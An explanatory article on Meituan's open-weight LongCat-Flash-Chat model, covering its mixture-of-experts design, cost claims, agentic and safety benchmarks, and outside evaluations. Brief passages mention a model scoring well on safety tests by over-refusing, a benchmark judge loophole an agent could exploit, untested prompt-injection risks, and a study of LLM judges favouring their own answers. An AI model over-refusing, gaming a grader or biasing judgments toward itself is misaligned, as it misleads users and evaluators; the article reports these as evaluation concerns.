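# LongCat-Flash-Chat: Meituan's 2025 open-weight language model, its claimed performance and its reception

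## What did Meituan release on 1 September 2025?

On 1 September 2025, the Chinese delivery company Meituan released LongCat-Flash-Chat, a large language model, which writes text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The model is open-weight, which means that anyone may download its trained parameters and run it. It has 560 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training that determine what it writes, and uses about 27 billion of them for each token. Meituan claimed that it matched the leading models that answer without extended reasoning, and that it was particularly strong at agentic tasks, which take several steps, such as calling a booking system, reading the result and questioning the customer.

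Meituan is a delivery company that Wang Xing founded in Beijing in 2010. LongCat is the name of its family of AI models and of the team that builds them. Meituan was using LongCat internally by early 2025, in tools for coding and meetings and in customer service, according to an AI-generated digest attached to Caixin Global's *Meituan Enters Open-Source AI Race With LongCat Model* (2025). The September release was the company's first public contribution under what it calls its "Building LLM" strategy, according to Open Source For You's *Meituan Joins Open Source AI With LongCat-Flash-Chat On GitHub* (2025). Meituan has since released larger models. Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*, reported the June 2026 launch of LongCat-2.0, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and LongCat-2.5 came out on 2 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Meituan launches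 LongCat-2.5 multimodal AI model for extended coding tasks* (2026). On an earnings call in August 2026, Wang told investors that Meituan would not become a "token factory" and that its models were there to support its main business, as 秦 (2026) reported for The Beijing News in *美团发布LongCat-2.5大模型，“国芯国模”实现新突破*.

### The contents of the release

Meituan published the model on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models, and on GitHub, the main one for sharing code. It also opened a website where anyone could chat with the model. The Meituan LongCat Team's *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes the model's design and training. LongCat-Flash is the underlying model, and LongCat-Flash-Chat is the version the team tuned for conversation and tool use.

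Two open-source programs for serving language models, SGLang and vLLM, could run the model. The team explained how to use SGLang in *LongCat-Flash*, a post on the blog of LMSYS, the research organisation behind that program. According to the post, the smallest workable set-up is a server with eight Nvidia H20 chips of 141 gigabytes each, using a compressed copy of the weights at one byte per parameter. The uncompressed copy uses two bytes per parameter, so the weights alone take up about 1,120 gigabytes, and it needs sixteen H800 chips of 80 gigabytes each. Anyone is permitted to run the model, but few individuals own the necessary hardware.

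Meituan released the model's weights and code under the MIT licence, a very liberal licence that allows commercial use and modification, according to *LongCat-Flash-Chat*, the model card (documentation page) on Hugging Face. The company's announcement, which survives in a copy on BestHub titled *LongCat-Flash-Chat*, says that users may train derivative models and may distil this one, that is, train another model on its outputs. However, the model card states that the licence grants no rights to Meituan's trademarks or patents. A firm that builds a product on the weights therefore lacks the express protection against patent claims that some other open-source licences provide.

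Meituan released only the finished checkpoint and kept back the training data. The team describes in some detail how it extracted text from web pages, filtered out poor documents, removed duplicates and, in a later stage, raised science, mathematics and code to 70% of the mixture. The datasets on Meituan's Hugging Face page are mostly benchmarks, and none is a pre-training corpus. An outsider can run, probe and retrain the model, but can't repeat the original training or search the corpus for test questions. The hosting company immers.cloud therefore goes too far when it credits the technical reports with making Meituan's methods reproducible.

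The best release date to use is 1 September 2025, though some listings date the model to August. The official LongCat account announced the model that morning, Beijing time, according to Deep News' *Meituan Releases and Open-Sources LongCat-Flash-Chat* (2025), and Hugging Face's *LongCatFlash* documentation gives the same date. LLM Stats' *LongCat-Flash-Chat* gives 29 August, although another field on the same page lists the date as unknown. The August date probably comes from the Hugging Face repository, which PromptLayer's *LongCat-Flash-Chat* lists as created on 29 August. But an owner can keep a repository private after creating it, so the creation date is weak evidence of when the public could see it. The developer Tim Kellogg linked to the Hugging Face page in *Longcat-Flash-Chat (560B)* (2025), a thread dated 31 August, so the page may have gone up a little before the announcement.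 However, the thread gives no time zone, and the evening of 31 August in America is already the morning of 1 September in Beijing, so none of this establishes that the weights were public a full day before the announcement.

### How the model works

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers modifies in turn. A conventional model uses all its parameters to process every token. LongCat-Flash is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which means that its layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The parameters used for a token are called its activated parameters. Their number largely determines how much arithmetic the model does, while the total number of parameters determines how much memory it needs. LongCat-Flash needs as much memory as a conventional model with 560 billion parameters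 but does roughly as much arithmetic as one with 27 billion.

Meituan also labels the model "non-thinking", meaning that it replies directly instead of first writing a long chain of reasoning, which is often many times the length of the answer. Replying directly is faster and cheaper but usually less accurate on hard problems. LongCat-Flash-Chat can still work through a problem in steps within its answer, and its training included mathematical solutions with the steps written out.

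Up to this point the design is a common one. The less usual part is that LongCat-Flash spends different amounts of computation on different tokens. Each of its 28 layers has 512 ordinary experts and 256 "zero-computation" experts, which simply return whatever they receive. In every layer, each token goes through the same procedure:

1. The router gives each of the 768 experts a score for this token.
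2. It adds to each score a bias, a correction that belongs to that expert, and picks the 12 experts with the highest totals.
3. The ordinary experts among the 12 process the token. The zero-computation experts return it unchanged, at no cost.
4. The layer adds up the 12 outputs, weighting each by the expert's original score, without the bias.

Each layer always selects 12 experts per token, but the number that do any computation can range from 0 to 12. Kellogg at first mistook this for a loop that keeps computing on a difficult token until it is done, but an hour later he had correctly worked out that some of the experts "are actually nothing at all".

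Left alone, a model trained this way drifts towards using the ordinary experts nearly all the time, since more computation helps it predict and nothing in the training objective charges for it. The biases are there to stop that. After each training step the team's software changes the bias of ordinary expert $i$ by

$$\Delta b_i = \mu\left(\frac{K_e}{K}\cdot\frac{1}{N} - \frac{T_i}{K\,T_{\text{all}}}\right)$$

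where $K$ is the number of experts picked (12), $K_e$ the number of ordinary experts wanted on average (8), $N$ the number of ordinary experts (512), $T_i$ the number of tokens that went to expert $i$, $T_{\text{all}}$ the number of tokens in the batch, and $\mu$ a step size. With these values the bracket is zero when an expert receives exactly one token in 64. If it receives more, its bias falls and the router picks it less often. If it receives less, its bias rises. The zero-computation experts need no correction of their own, because once the ordinary experts fill 8 of the 12 places on average, the other 4 are all that is left. The team describes the mechanism as a PID controller, the feedback device that also keeps an oven at its set temperature. According to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report*, the average settled to within 1% of its target after about 20 billion tokens, a thousandth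 of the training run.

The published parameter counts are consistent with this design. A token routed only to zero-computation experts in every layer would activate 18.6 billion parameters, the part of the network that all tokens pass through, while a token routed only to ordinary experts would activate 31.3 billion. Dividing the difference of 12.7 billion by 12 gives about 1.06 billion parameters for each place that an ordinary expert fills. Eight such places add 8.5 billion to the 18.6 billion, for a total of 27.1 billion, which agrees with the stated average of about 27 billion.

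That 1.06 billion counts one expert in each of the 28 layers, so a single expert has about 38 million parameters. The network's dimensions give the same number. If each expert consists of three matrices of 6,144 by 2,048, as is usual in current models, it has 37.7 million parameters. At that size, 512 experts in each of 28 layers have 541 billion parameters, and adding the 18.6 billion that every token uses brings the total to 560 billion. About 97% of the model's parameters are therefore in the experts, and each token uses very few of them.

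The team compared two smaller models that used the same amount of compute on average, one that always activated 6 billion parameters and one that varied between 4.2 and 7.0 billion. The variable model had the lower prediction error throughout training. This is decent evidence that varying the number of active parameters helps at small scale, but Meituan published no such comparison at 560 billion parameters, which would have meant paying for a second full training run.

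The team also looked at which tokens get more computation. In the first layer, articles, prepositions, numbers and punctuation get fewer working experts, roughly as one would hope. The pattern in the last layer is less clear. Across whole benchmarks, English text gets more computation than Chinese or mathematical text, which is slightly at odds with Meituan's description of a budget that goes to "important" tokens. The router has learned where extra computation lowers prediction error within a fixed average, and calling those tokens important is an interpretation.

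The other departure from common practice is a shortcut that reduces the time chips spend waiting for data, an idea the team took from earlier work by Cai and colleagues. A model of this size is spread over many chips, with different experts on different chips. In each layer, a token's data must travel to the chips that hold its chosen experts, and the results must travel back. In a plain MoE design, much of the hardware sits idle during both transfers. Each LongCat-Flash layer contains two attention blocks (the parts that relate a token to the ones before it) and some ordinary dense blocks alongside the experts. The shortcut sends the first attention block's output straight to the experts, so the chips can run the dense blocks and the second attention block while the expert data is in transit.

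The shortcut reduced the share of training time lost to exposed communication from 25.3% to 8.4%. Reordering the network could easily have made it perform worse, so the team trained models of up to 193 billion total parameters with and without the shortcut to check. Their error curves were nearly identical.

### The speed and cost claims

Meituan attached three efficiency figures to the release. They are its own measurements, and each holds under particular conditions.

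Meituan trained the model on more than 20 trillion tokens within 30 days. This covers pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, but not the later tuning for chat. The team used "tens of thousands of accelerators" but doesn't name the chip, so no one can calculate the training cost from the 30 days. The claim is still easy to believe. The run needed about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per activated parameter per token. Assuming 20,000 chips running for 30 days, that is some 60 trillion operations per second per chip, well below what current data-centre chips can do. The reported reliability is more impressive, if accurate. The team counts 20 hardware faults, all of which its software handled without human help, and says 98.48% of the time was productive.

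The claimed speed of over 100 tokens per second and cost of $0.70 per million output tokens both apply to the same setting of the same machines. The team ran the model on 128 H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's Hopper generation, with an average context of 5,000 tokens. Serving more users at once on such a cluster makes the output slower for each of them. The table shows three of the settings the team measured, along with figures for DeepSeek-V3, another large Chinese MoE model, which the team took from DeepSeek's own publications. The last column uses the team's assumption that an H800 costs $2 per hour.

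| Model and setting | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second for each chip | Implied cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash, fastest | 100.5 | 804 | $0.69 |
| LongCat-Flash, middle | 68.9 | 2,205 | $0.25 |
| LongCat-Flash, slowest of the three | 35 | 3,785 | $0.15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20 | 2,324 | $0.24 |

The $0.70 is the cost at top speed, and the model is much cheaper to run at lower speeds. The comparison with DeepSeek-V3 is, if anything, better for Meituan than the headline numbers, because LongCat-Flash produces text more than three times as fast for each user at about the same cost per token. But this isn't a controlled test, since DeepSeek measured its own system months earlier, at a context of 4,096 tokens.

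Part of the speed comes from a small helper network that guesses the next token in advance, so the main model can check the guess instead of generating the token from scratch. The team found that the main model accepted about 90% of the guesses. The model's smaller number of layers also helps, at 28 compared with 61 in DeepSeek-V3.

The $0.70 also doesn't cover everything a price would. It includes only the rent of the chips that generate text, at full load, and excludes idle hours, staff, profit and the separate machines that read prompts. Leaving out those machines matters for agentic work, because an agent rereads a growing record of its earlier steps and tool results each time it acts, and may read far more than it writes. The model's high speed also matters for agents. A tool call is typically only 30 to 100 tokens long, so at 100 tokens per second the model can write one in a second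 or less, and a task with dozens of calls can proceed without long pauses.

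## What did Meituan claim about agentic tasks and tool use, and how did it measure them?

Meituan claimed that LongCat-Flash-Chat had "exceptional strengths in agentic tasks" and a "clear advantage" in using tools, but its own scores only partly support this. The model ranked first of seven on one section of a public customer-service test and on a test that Meituan wrote. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher on the other agentic and coding tests covered here, sometimes by a very small margin.

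### Training the model to use tools

The LongCat team began by tracing the difficulty of agentic tasks, leaving aside specialist skills such as programming, to three sources: how much reasoning it takes to turn scattered information into what the task needs, how large and interdependent the set of tools is, and how hard the user is to deal with. In its account, the model can get information from both tools and the user. It can call tools as often as it likes, but the tools depend on one another, so it must look up an order before changing it, for example. The user knows things that no tool can supply but dislikes being disturbed and volunteers little, so a good agent asks few, well-chosen questions.

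Good training problems were scarce, so the team built a system of specialised AI agents to write them, with a setting for each kind of difficulty:

1. One agent invents a user, including how the person talks, how willing they are to communicate and how much they reveal.
2. Another supplies the tools. The team listed 40 domains, had models think up 1,600 applications within them, and built 80,000 mock tools for those applications. The tools form a network linked by their dependencies. A random walk through the network picks out a connected group of a chosen size, and a larger group makes a harder task.
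3. A third agent writes the user's request, with a controlled number of constraints and reasoning steps.
4. A fourth fills in the surroundings, such as products, places, times and weather, and adds decoys that look right but aren't.
5. A fifth writes a checklist for judging the result. The record of a long task may be too long to judge in one go, so the system reads it a stretch at a time and updates the checklist as it goes.
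6. Two more agents check the quality of the tasks and remove near-duplicates.

The team selected good solutions to these tasks for a first round of training and kept some of the tasks for later rounds, in which the model explored its own solutions. To prepare the model for long tasks, the team extended its context, the amount of text it can take in at once, to 128,000 tokens. For coding, the team assembled at least 10,000 packaged software environments with tests and collected thousands of examples in which an agent fixed a bug or added a feature and passed every test.

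This is a sensible method, and the team acknowledges that its approach to generating tools resembles the one the Chinese company Moonshot used for its Kimi-K2 model. But the team doesn't say how many tasks it ended up with or compare the model with one trained without them, so the synthetic tasks are a plausible but untested explanation for the agentic scores.

### The scores

The table shows Meituan's results on five tests, all in per cent. In τ²-Bench, a model serves simulated customers of a telecom company, an airline and a shop. AceBench tests whether a model calls tools correctly. VitaBench is Meituan's own test of delivery, in-store and travel tasks. In TerminalBench, a model carries out tasks on a computer's command line, and in SWE-Bench-Verified it must fix real bugs in open-source software.

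| Test | LongCat-Flash-Chat | Claude Sonnet 4 | Kimi-K2 | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, telecom | 73.68 | 46.20 | 67.50 | 35.20 | 38.50 | 22.50 | 16.50 |
| τ²-Bench, airline | 58.00 | 60.00 | 54.20 | 56.00 | 46.00 | 36.00 | 41.50 |
| τ²-Bench, retail | 71.27 | 80.00 | 70.80 | 74.10 | 64.90 | 70.50 | 64.80 |
| AceBench | 76.10 | 76.20* | 82.20 | 80.10* | 69.70 | 71.10 | 74.50* |
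| VitaBench | 24.30 | 23.00 | 18.20 | 19.00 | 20.30 | 8.50 | 8.00 |
| TerminalBench | 39.51 | 40.74 | 25.93 | 28.40 | 31.30* | 17.28 | 12.35 |
| SWE-Bench-Verified | 60.40 | 68.00* | 64.60 | 48.60 | 66.00* | 42.00 | 40.60 |

Meituan copied the six scores marked with asterisks from other public reports, so some of the comparisons are inexact. On AceBench, for example, Meituan described the tools in the prompt instead of using the models' built-in function-calling format, and the copied scores may come from a different setup. Under those conditions, a gap of 0.1 points between LongCat and Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't show that either model is better.

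Meituan also ran DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 with their thinking modes off. This is a fair comparison of models that answer directly, but a developer choosing a model for an agent could turn thinking on.

LongCat's coding scores are respectable but not the best. The TerminalBench percentages are consistent with a set of 81 tasks, which would mean LongCat solved 32 and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 33, so the two are about level and well ahead of the rest. On SWE-Bench-Verified, LongCat came fourth. Two of the three models above it have scores copied from other sources. The third, Kimi-K2, does not, and it beat LongCat by about four points.

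### The lead on τ²-Bench

Meituan's strongest public evidence for its agentic claims comes from τ²-Bench, where the team described LongCat as "notably outperforming other models". LongCat averages 67.7 across the telecom, airline and retail settings, ahead of Kimi-K2 at 64.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 at 62.1. But this lead comes entirely from telecom. On airline and retail alone, LongCat averages 64.6, behind Claude Sonnet 4 at 70.0 and GPT-4.1 at 65.1.

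In the telecom setting, the simulated customer has tools too, such as the settings on a phone, and the agent has to talk the customer through using them. That's a useful skill for a support agent, and LongCat's 27-point lead over Claude Sonnet 4 is too big to be luck. But the setting covers only one kind of customer service, so the result doesn't show that LongCat is better at tool use in general.

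The test also has faults. Meituan's researchers switched to a revised version in January 2026 because the original "contains noisy data" (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models*). The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), also from Meituan, adds that the simulated customer sometimes behaves abnormally. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report from the Chinese company StepFun on its own model, describes wrong reference answers in the airline setting. StepFun used a corrected version and gave the simulated retail and telecom customers an extra instruction so that they wouldn't end conversations incorrectly.

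These faults affect every model, and although I don't know how large their effects are, they are unlikely to produce a gap as wide as the one in telecom. But they make the airline scores a poor basis for ranking LongCat, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, which scored within four points of one another.

Results from a smaller Meituan model hint at where the telecom score comes from. Liu and colleagues trained LongCat-Flash-Lite, which has about an eighth as many parameters as LongCat-Flash-Chat, on the same data recipe. On the revised τ²-Bench it scored 72.8 in telecom, 73.1 in retail and 58.0 in airline, almost exactly what the larger model had scored on the original. On VitaBench it scored only 7.0. The test versions differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But if a much smaller model can match the larger one on τ²-Bench and fall so far behind it on VitaBench, a high τ²-Bench score probably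 depends heavily on the training data and is weak evidence of general ability as an agent.

### VitaBench and the lead that didn't last

Meituan published LongCat-Flash-Chat's score of 24.30 on VitaBench before outsiders had access to the test. The team promised to release it later, and did so in October 2025. *VitaBench* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes how the test works. All 16 authors worked at Meituan, one as an intern from Fudan University.

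The test has 400 tasks and 66 tools, covering food and product delivery, dining and other in-store services, and travel booking. These are Meituan's own lines of business, and the tasks draw on real user requests and anonymised profiles from platforms offering these services. The headline score uses the 100 tasks that combine more than one kind of service. A language model, GPT-4.1, plays the customer. It is given all the requirements but reveals them gradually, and mentions some only if asked. The agent has to search through shops, hotels or trains, including planted options that break one of the requirements.

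A second language model then checks the record against a checklist written by people, with items such as "restaurant within 500m". The agent fails the task if it misses any item, which partly explains the low scores. An agent with a 90% chance of satisfying each of ten independent items would complete the whole task only 35% of the time.

Language models playing the customer and the judge could easily make mistakes, so the researchers checked both. On one model's attempts, the judge's verdict matched that of human annotators for 95% of tasks. Without the checklist, the judge passed 91% of tasks instead of 20% and agreed with the humans on only 22%, so its accuracy depended mostly on the checklist. The simulated customer was less reliable, and caused about 9% of the 76 failures examined. The judge also never withdraws a tick, so in principle an agent could meet a requirement, undo it later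 and still pass.

The paper's results differ from the ones that Meituan published at release:

| Model, without thinking | Score at release | Score in the later paper |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 | 21.3 |
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 24.3 | 20.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 20.3 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.0 | 5.8 |

LongCat no longer led Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Opus 4.1, which Meituan hadn't included at release, scored 21.8, ahead of both. The paper also gives scores of 24.3 for LongCat-Flash-Thinking, a separate reasoning model, and 23.0 for Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking turned on.

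LongCat-Flash-Chat and Claude Sonnet 4 seem about equal on VitaBench, and neither ordering of the two means much. Each score in the later paper comes from four attempts at each of 100 tasks, so the one-point difference amounts to four attempts out of 400. Individual models' scores also moved by up to six points between the two sets of results, which suggests that Meituan changed the test or how it ran it. LongCat's result is good for an open-weight model, though GLM-4.5, another open-weight Chinese model, was only 0.3 points behind. LongCat succeeded on all four attempts in just 2 of the 100 tasks, so it is still far from a dependable agent.

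Even rough equality may overstate LongCat's ability, because its training tasks closely resemble the test. Both vary the same three kinds of difficulty, use simulated customers with set personalities, and judge a long record piece by piece against a checklist. To guard against leaked questions, Meituan removed web pages and code that shared a run of 13 words or tokens with a list of test sets, and discarded synthetic questions that were too close in meaning to a test question. These filters catch copied questions but can't remove the advantage of having practised on the same kind of task, which rivals trained elsewhere may not have had.

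Alibaba's Qwen team and ByteDance's Seed team have nevertheless cited *VitaBench*, according to a copy of its code repository. In January 2026 Meituan corrected the test's data and tools and adopted a stronger judge and a stricter standard, so newer scores aren't comparable with those in either column of the table.

LongCat-Flash-Chat did less well on a successor test. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Meituan and several universities, tested whether agents can work out a user's preferences from past conversations and purchases, and keep up as those preferences change. LongCat-Flash-Chat succeeded on 29.8% of tasks when it could see the full history, ranking eighth of ten non-thinking models. Most of the models above it were newer, but GLM-4.5 and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 weren't, and LongCat had beaten both on the original VitaBench.

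### Conflicting scores for rivals

The technical report has two versions, which give different information about some of LongCat's rivals. Kimi-K2 scores 82.20 on AceBench in one version and 71.70 in the other. The lower score would move LongCat from fourth place to a near tie for second with Claude Sonnet 4. For SWE-Bench-Verified, according to one version, the team took the scores of both DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 from other reports, while according to the other, DeepSeek-V3.1 was the only exception to the common set-up.

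It's unclear which version is later. Meituan's model card still listed 82.20 in July 2026, ten months after the release, which is a modest reason to prefer that figure. The choice affects LongCat's rank on AceBench, but GPT-4.1 is ahead of it with either figure.

### Safety training and safety scores

Meituan trained the model to follow a content policy with more than 40 categories of request. The policy assigns each request one of five responses: comply, comply with guideline, soft refuse, soft refuse with guideline, or hard refuse. Meituan doesn't publish the policy or any examples, so the exact boundaries between these responses are unknown.

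To produce training data, the team gathered requests from general text, internal reports on business risks, government question-and-answer material and hostile prompts written by language models. Software sorted the requests into categories, and people checked the labels. The team then generated a response of the prescribed type for each request, and people reviewed the responses before training.

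It tested the result on private questions in four areas. Meituan gives no scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Area | LongCat-Flash-Chat | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-235B | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 83.98 | 82.79 | 80.82 | 66.56 | 56.19 | 53.91 |
| Criminal | 91.24 | 87.83 | 89.13 | 87.58 | 81.58 | 77.19 |
| Misinformation | 81.72 | 83.17 | 77.76 | 54.91 | 45.49 | 42.68 |
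| Privacy | 93.98 | 98.80 | 98.80 | 100.00 | 98.80 | 96.39 |

LongCat scored highest on "Harmful", which includes violence, hate speech, self-harm and adult content, and on "Criminal". It scored lowest on "Privacy", but by only a few answers. The privacy percentages are consistent with a set of just 83 questions, of which LongCat would have failed five, Kimi-K2 three and Claude Sonnet 4 none.

The wide gaps on "Harmful" and "Misinformation" are harder to interpret, because the team doesn't explain what counts as a safe answer. If it graded answers against its own content policy, a model trained on that policy would have an advantage, and a low score for Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 could mean only that Anthropic and OpenAI have different policies. The team also gives no score for refusing harmless requests, and a model can score well on a test like this by refusing too much.

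The larger omission is agent safety. Meituan promoted the model for its ability to act, but all four areas deal with the content of requests and answers. The team reports no test of whether LongCat follows malicious instructions hidden in a web page or a tool's output, takes harmful actions with its tools, or does something costly without asking the user first. It also reports no test of whether the model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. That omission matters more for an open-weight model because Meituan can't withdraw the weights once people have downloaded them. The model card leaves it to developers to assess accuracy, safety and fairness before using the model in sensitive settings.

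## What did tests outside Meituan find?

Most of the outside evidence on LongCat-Flash-Chat concerns conversation. In blind votes, people ranked it below most of the rivals in Meituan's tables, but high for mathematics and programming. A university group in Chengdu tested it as a judge of other models' answers and found it perceptive but strongly biased towards its own answers. There is no known outside test of this exact model on agentic tasks, the strength Meituan advertised most.

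### How LMArena turns votes into ranks

The votes come from LMArena, a public leaderboard that researchers at UC Berkeley launched as Chatbot Arena. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. By September 2025 the site had collected over 3.5 million votes on more than 400 models, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm. The main text ranking measures how much people like a model's answers, so it isn't evidence of how well the model uses tools.

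LMArena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of model A beating model B depends only on the gap between their scores $s_A$ and $s_B$:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(s_B - s_A)/400}}$$

Two models with equal scores each win half the time, and a model that is 100 points ahead wins 64% of the time. The site's software calculates the scores that make the actual votes most likely, so a win over a strong model counts for more than a win over a weak one. Each score has a 95% confidence interval, which narrows as votes accumulate.

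On LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview*, as it stood on 17 October 2025, LongCat shared 29th place overall with OpenAI's o1, Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking turned on, and a thinking version of Qwen3-235B. LMArena calculated a model's rank as one plus the number of models that were clearly better, meaning that their whole interval lay above its own. Twenty-eight models were clearly better than LongCat. Another eight had better ranks but intervals that overlapped LongCat's, so 36 models ranked above it even though it was in 29th place.

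This method favors new models. A model with few votes has a wide interval, so fewer rivals are clearly better than it, and it ranks higher than it would with more votes. In October, LongCat had been public for less than seven weeks, so its rank was probably slightly too high.

By 11 February 2026 LongCat was 65th, with a score of 1399 ± 6 from 11,548 votes, according to Cherry AI's *Model Rankings* (2026), an automated copy of the LMArena board. The fall from 29th to 65th overstates the decline, because the February list is ordered by score. The nearest equivalent of the October figure is 56th, the top of LongCat's range of plausible ranks in February (56th to 79th). All 36 models that had ranked better in October were still ahead, and about two dozen of the others above LongCat were new to the board. Voters' opinion of LongCat had changed little, but companies had released better models.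 The scores imply that LongCat would win about 35% of votes against the February leader, a thinking version of Claude Opus 4.6 with a score of 1505.

### Strong at mathematics and code, weak at creative writing

LMArena also ranks models separately by type of prompt. An archived copy of the October page lacks column headings, but the ranks fit the usual order (hard prompts, coding, mathematics, creative writing, instruction following, longer queries, multi-turn conversations). For example, Alibaba's programming model Qwen3-Coder was 42nd overall but 8th in what should be the coding column, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini-high was 59th overall but 9th in what should be mathematics. The columns for hard prompts and instruction following are slightly less certain because there are no similarly specialized models to check them against.

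The table shows the October ranks of the seven models that Meituan had compared at release.

| Model | Overall | Hard prompts | Coding | Mathematics | Creative writing | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 11 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 11 | 13 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Kimi-K2 | 11 | 14 | 7 | 14 | 16 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13 | 16 | 7 | 38 | 8 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 30 | 48 | 9 | 8 | 15 |
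| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 29 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 49 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39 | 30 | 14 | 18 | 13 | 22 |

LongCat had the best rank of the seven in both coding and mathematics. These are good results, but 17 models shared first place in mathematics, and each category has fewer votes than the overall ranking, so ranks benefit more from statistical uncertainty. LongCat was far behind the other six in creative writing, which lowered its overall rank. It also ranked only 37th on longer queries.

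The mathematics votes roughly match Meituan's measurements. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* reports a score of 61.25% for LongCat on the 2025 AIME, an American school competition. That placed it third of the seven models, behind Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1 came last with 32%, as it did in the votes.

### Why voters and Meituan's chat scores disagree

The agreement is worse on general conversation. Meituan's main evidence there was ArenaHard-V2, which uses a language model instead of voters to compare a model's answers on a fixed set of prompts with those of a baseline model. Meituan also reported the best score of the seven on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. The next table compares both results with the February votes.

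| Model | ArenaHard-V2, from Meituan | IFEval, from Meituan | LMArena score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 88.20 | 88.54 | 1422 ± 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.10 | 86.69 | 1418 ± 6 |
| Kimi-K2 | 85.70 | 88.91 | 1417 ± 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.50 | 85.58 | 1413 ± 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.00 | 83.92 | 1410 ± 3 |
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 86.50 | 89.65 | 1399 ± 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.10 | 88.35 | 1390 ± 4 |

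LongCat ranked second of seven with the automated judge and sixth with the voters. The intervals show that the voters' preference for DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2 and GPT-4.1 is real, but it is small. LongCat trails them by 14 to 19 points, so it would win 47% or 48% of direct contests. The votes are consistent with a claim that LongCat is roughly comparable with these models, but not with a claim that it is better at general chat.

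ArenaHard-V2 and LMArena disagree widely on how LongCat compares with GPT-4.1. LongCat scored 86.5% on ArenaHard-V2 and GPT-4.1 scored 61.5%. If these are win rates against the same baseline, they correspond to a lead of about 240 points on LMArena's scale, enough for LongCat to win four in five direct contests. Without LongCat and GPT-4.1, the two rankings nearly match, with only Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3.1 changing places. ArenaHard-V2 tracks human preferences to some extent, but its scores seem too high for LongCat and too low for GPT-4.1.

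The choice of prompts explains part of the gap. ArenaHard-V2 focuses on hard prompts, while LMArena's users ask about anything, and LongCat did better on hard prompts than overall. But LongCat and GPT-4.1 tied for 16th place on hard prompts in October, so difficulty alone can't explain a gap of 25 percentage points.

The automated judge is a more likely cause. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared twelve such judges with human annotators in several languages and found that, on most criteria, most judges favoured longer answers more than people did. They also tended to favour answers from related models. The preference for length could have helped LongCat if its answers were longer than GPT-4.1's, but Meituan's table doesn't give lengths. StepFun used GPT-4.1 as the judge when it ran the same test for *Step 3.5 Flash*. If Meituan did too, favouritism towards related models is a poor explanation for GPT-4.1's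 last place, because GPT-4.1 was marking its own answers.

The IFEval result is easier to reconcile with the votes, because LongCat's lead was so small. The percentages match a set of 541 prompts, of which LongCat would have got 485 right and Kimi-K2 481. IFEval also covers only instructions that software can check, such as the length of an email, while voters can also judge whether the email is tactful. Voters did rank LongCat well above Kimi-K2 for instruction following, but below four of the other models.

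The votes are also an imperfect measure of quality, because voters can reward a confident tone or attractive formatting and may miss factual errors. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called Chatbot Arena the "go-to place for vibes-based evaluation". Companies can also tune a model to please voters. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had customised for human preference, which was different from the version it released. LMArena changed its policies and said, in a statement that Willison quotes, that Meta should have made this clearer.

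Later that month, Singh and colleagues argued more broadly in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that LMArena let a few large companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before the Llama 4 release. LMArena disputed the analysis, saying that it publishes scores only for the model a company releases and that testing before release helps companies find the version people prefer.

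Neither criticism explains LongCat's position very well. Selective testing might have raised the rank of some models above it, but LongCat also trails models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, which weren't the main targets of the complaint. The preference for style is more relevant, since it could hurt a model that is good at mathematics but writes dull prose. A lower rank for that reason would still be fair, because people who use a chat model have to read what it writes.

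### LongCat as a judge of answers

The most detailed outside experiment on this exact model comes from the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), Yang, Hu and colleagues asked whether language models favour their own answers when judging. This bias is hard to measure because a good model may prefer its own answer when that answer really is better.

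To get around this, the researchers gave 100 everyday prompts to 20 models, including LongCat. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote none of the answers, scored all 2,000 out of 10. The researchers treated two answers to the same prompt as equally good if their scores differed by no more than 0.25. They then asked LongCat to choose between its own answer and an equally good one from another model. They presented each pair in both orders and counted a win for LongCat's own answer only if it chose that answer both times.

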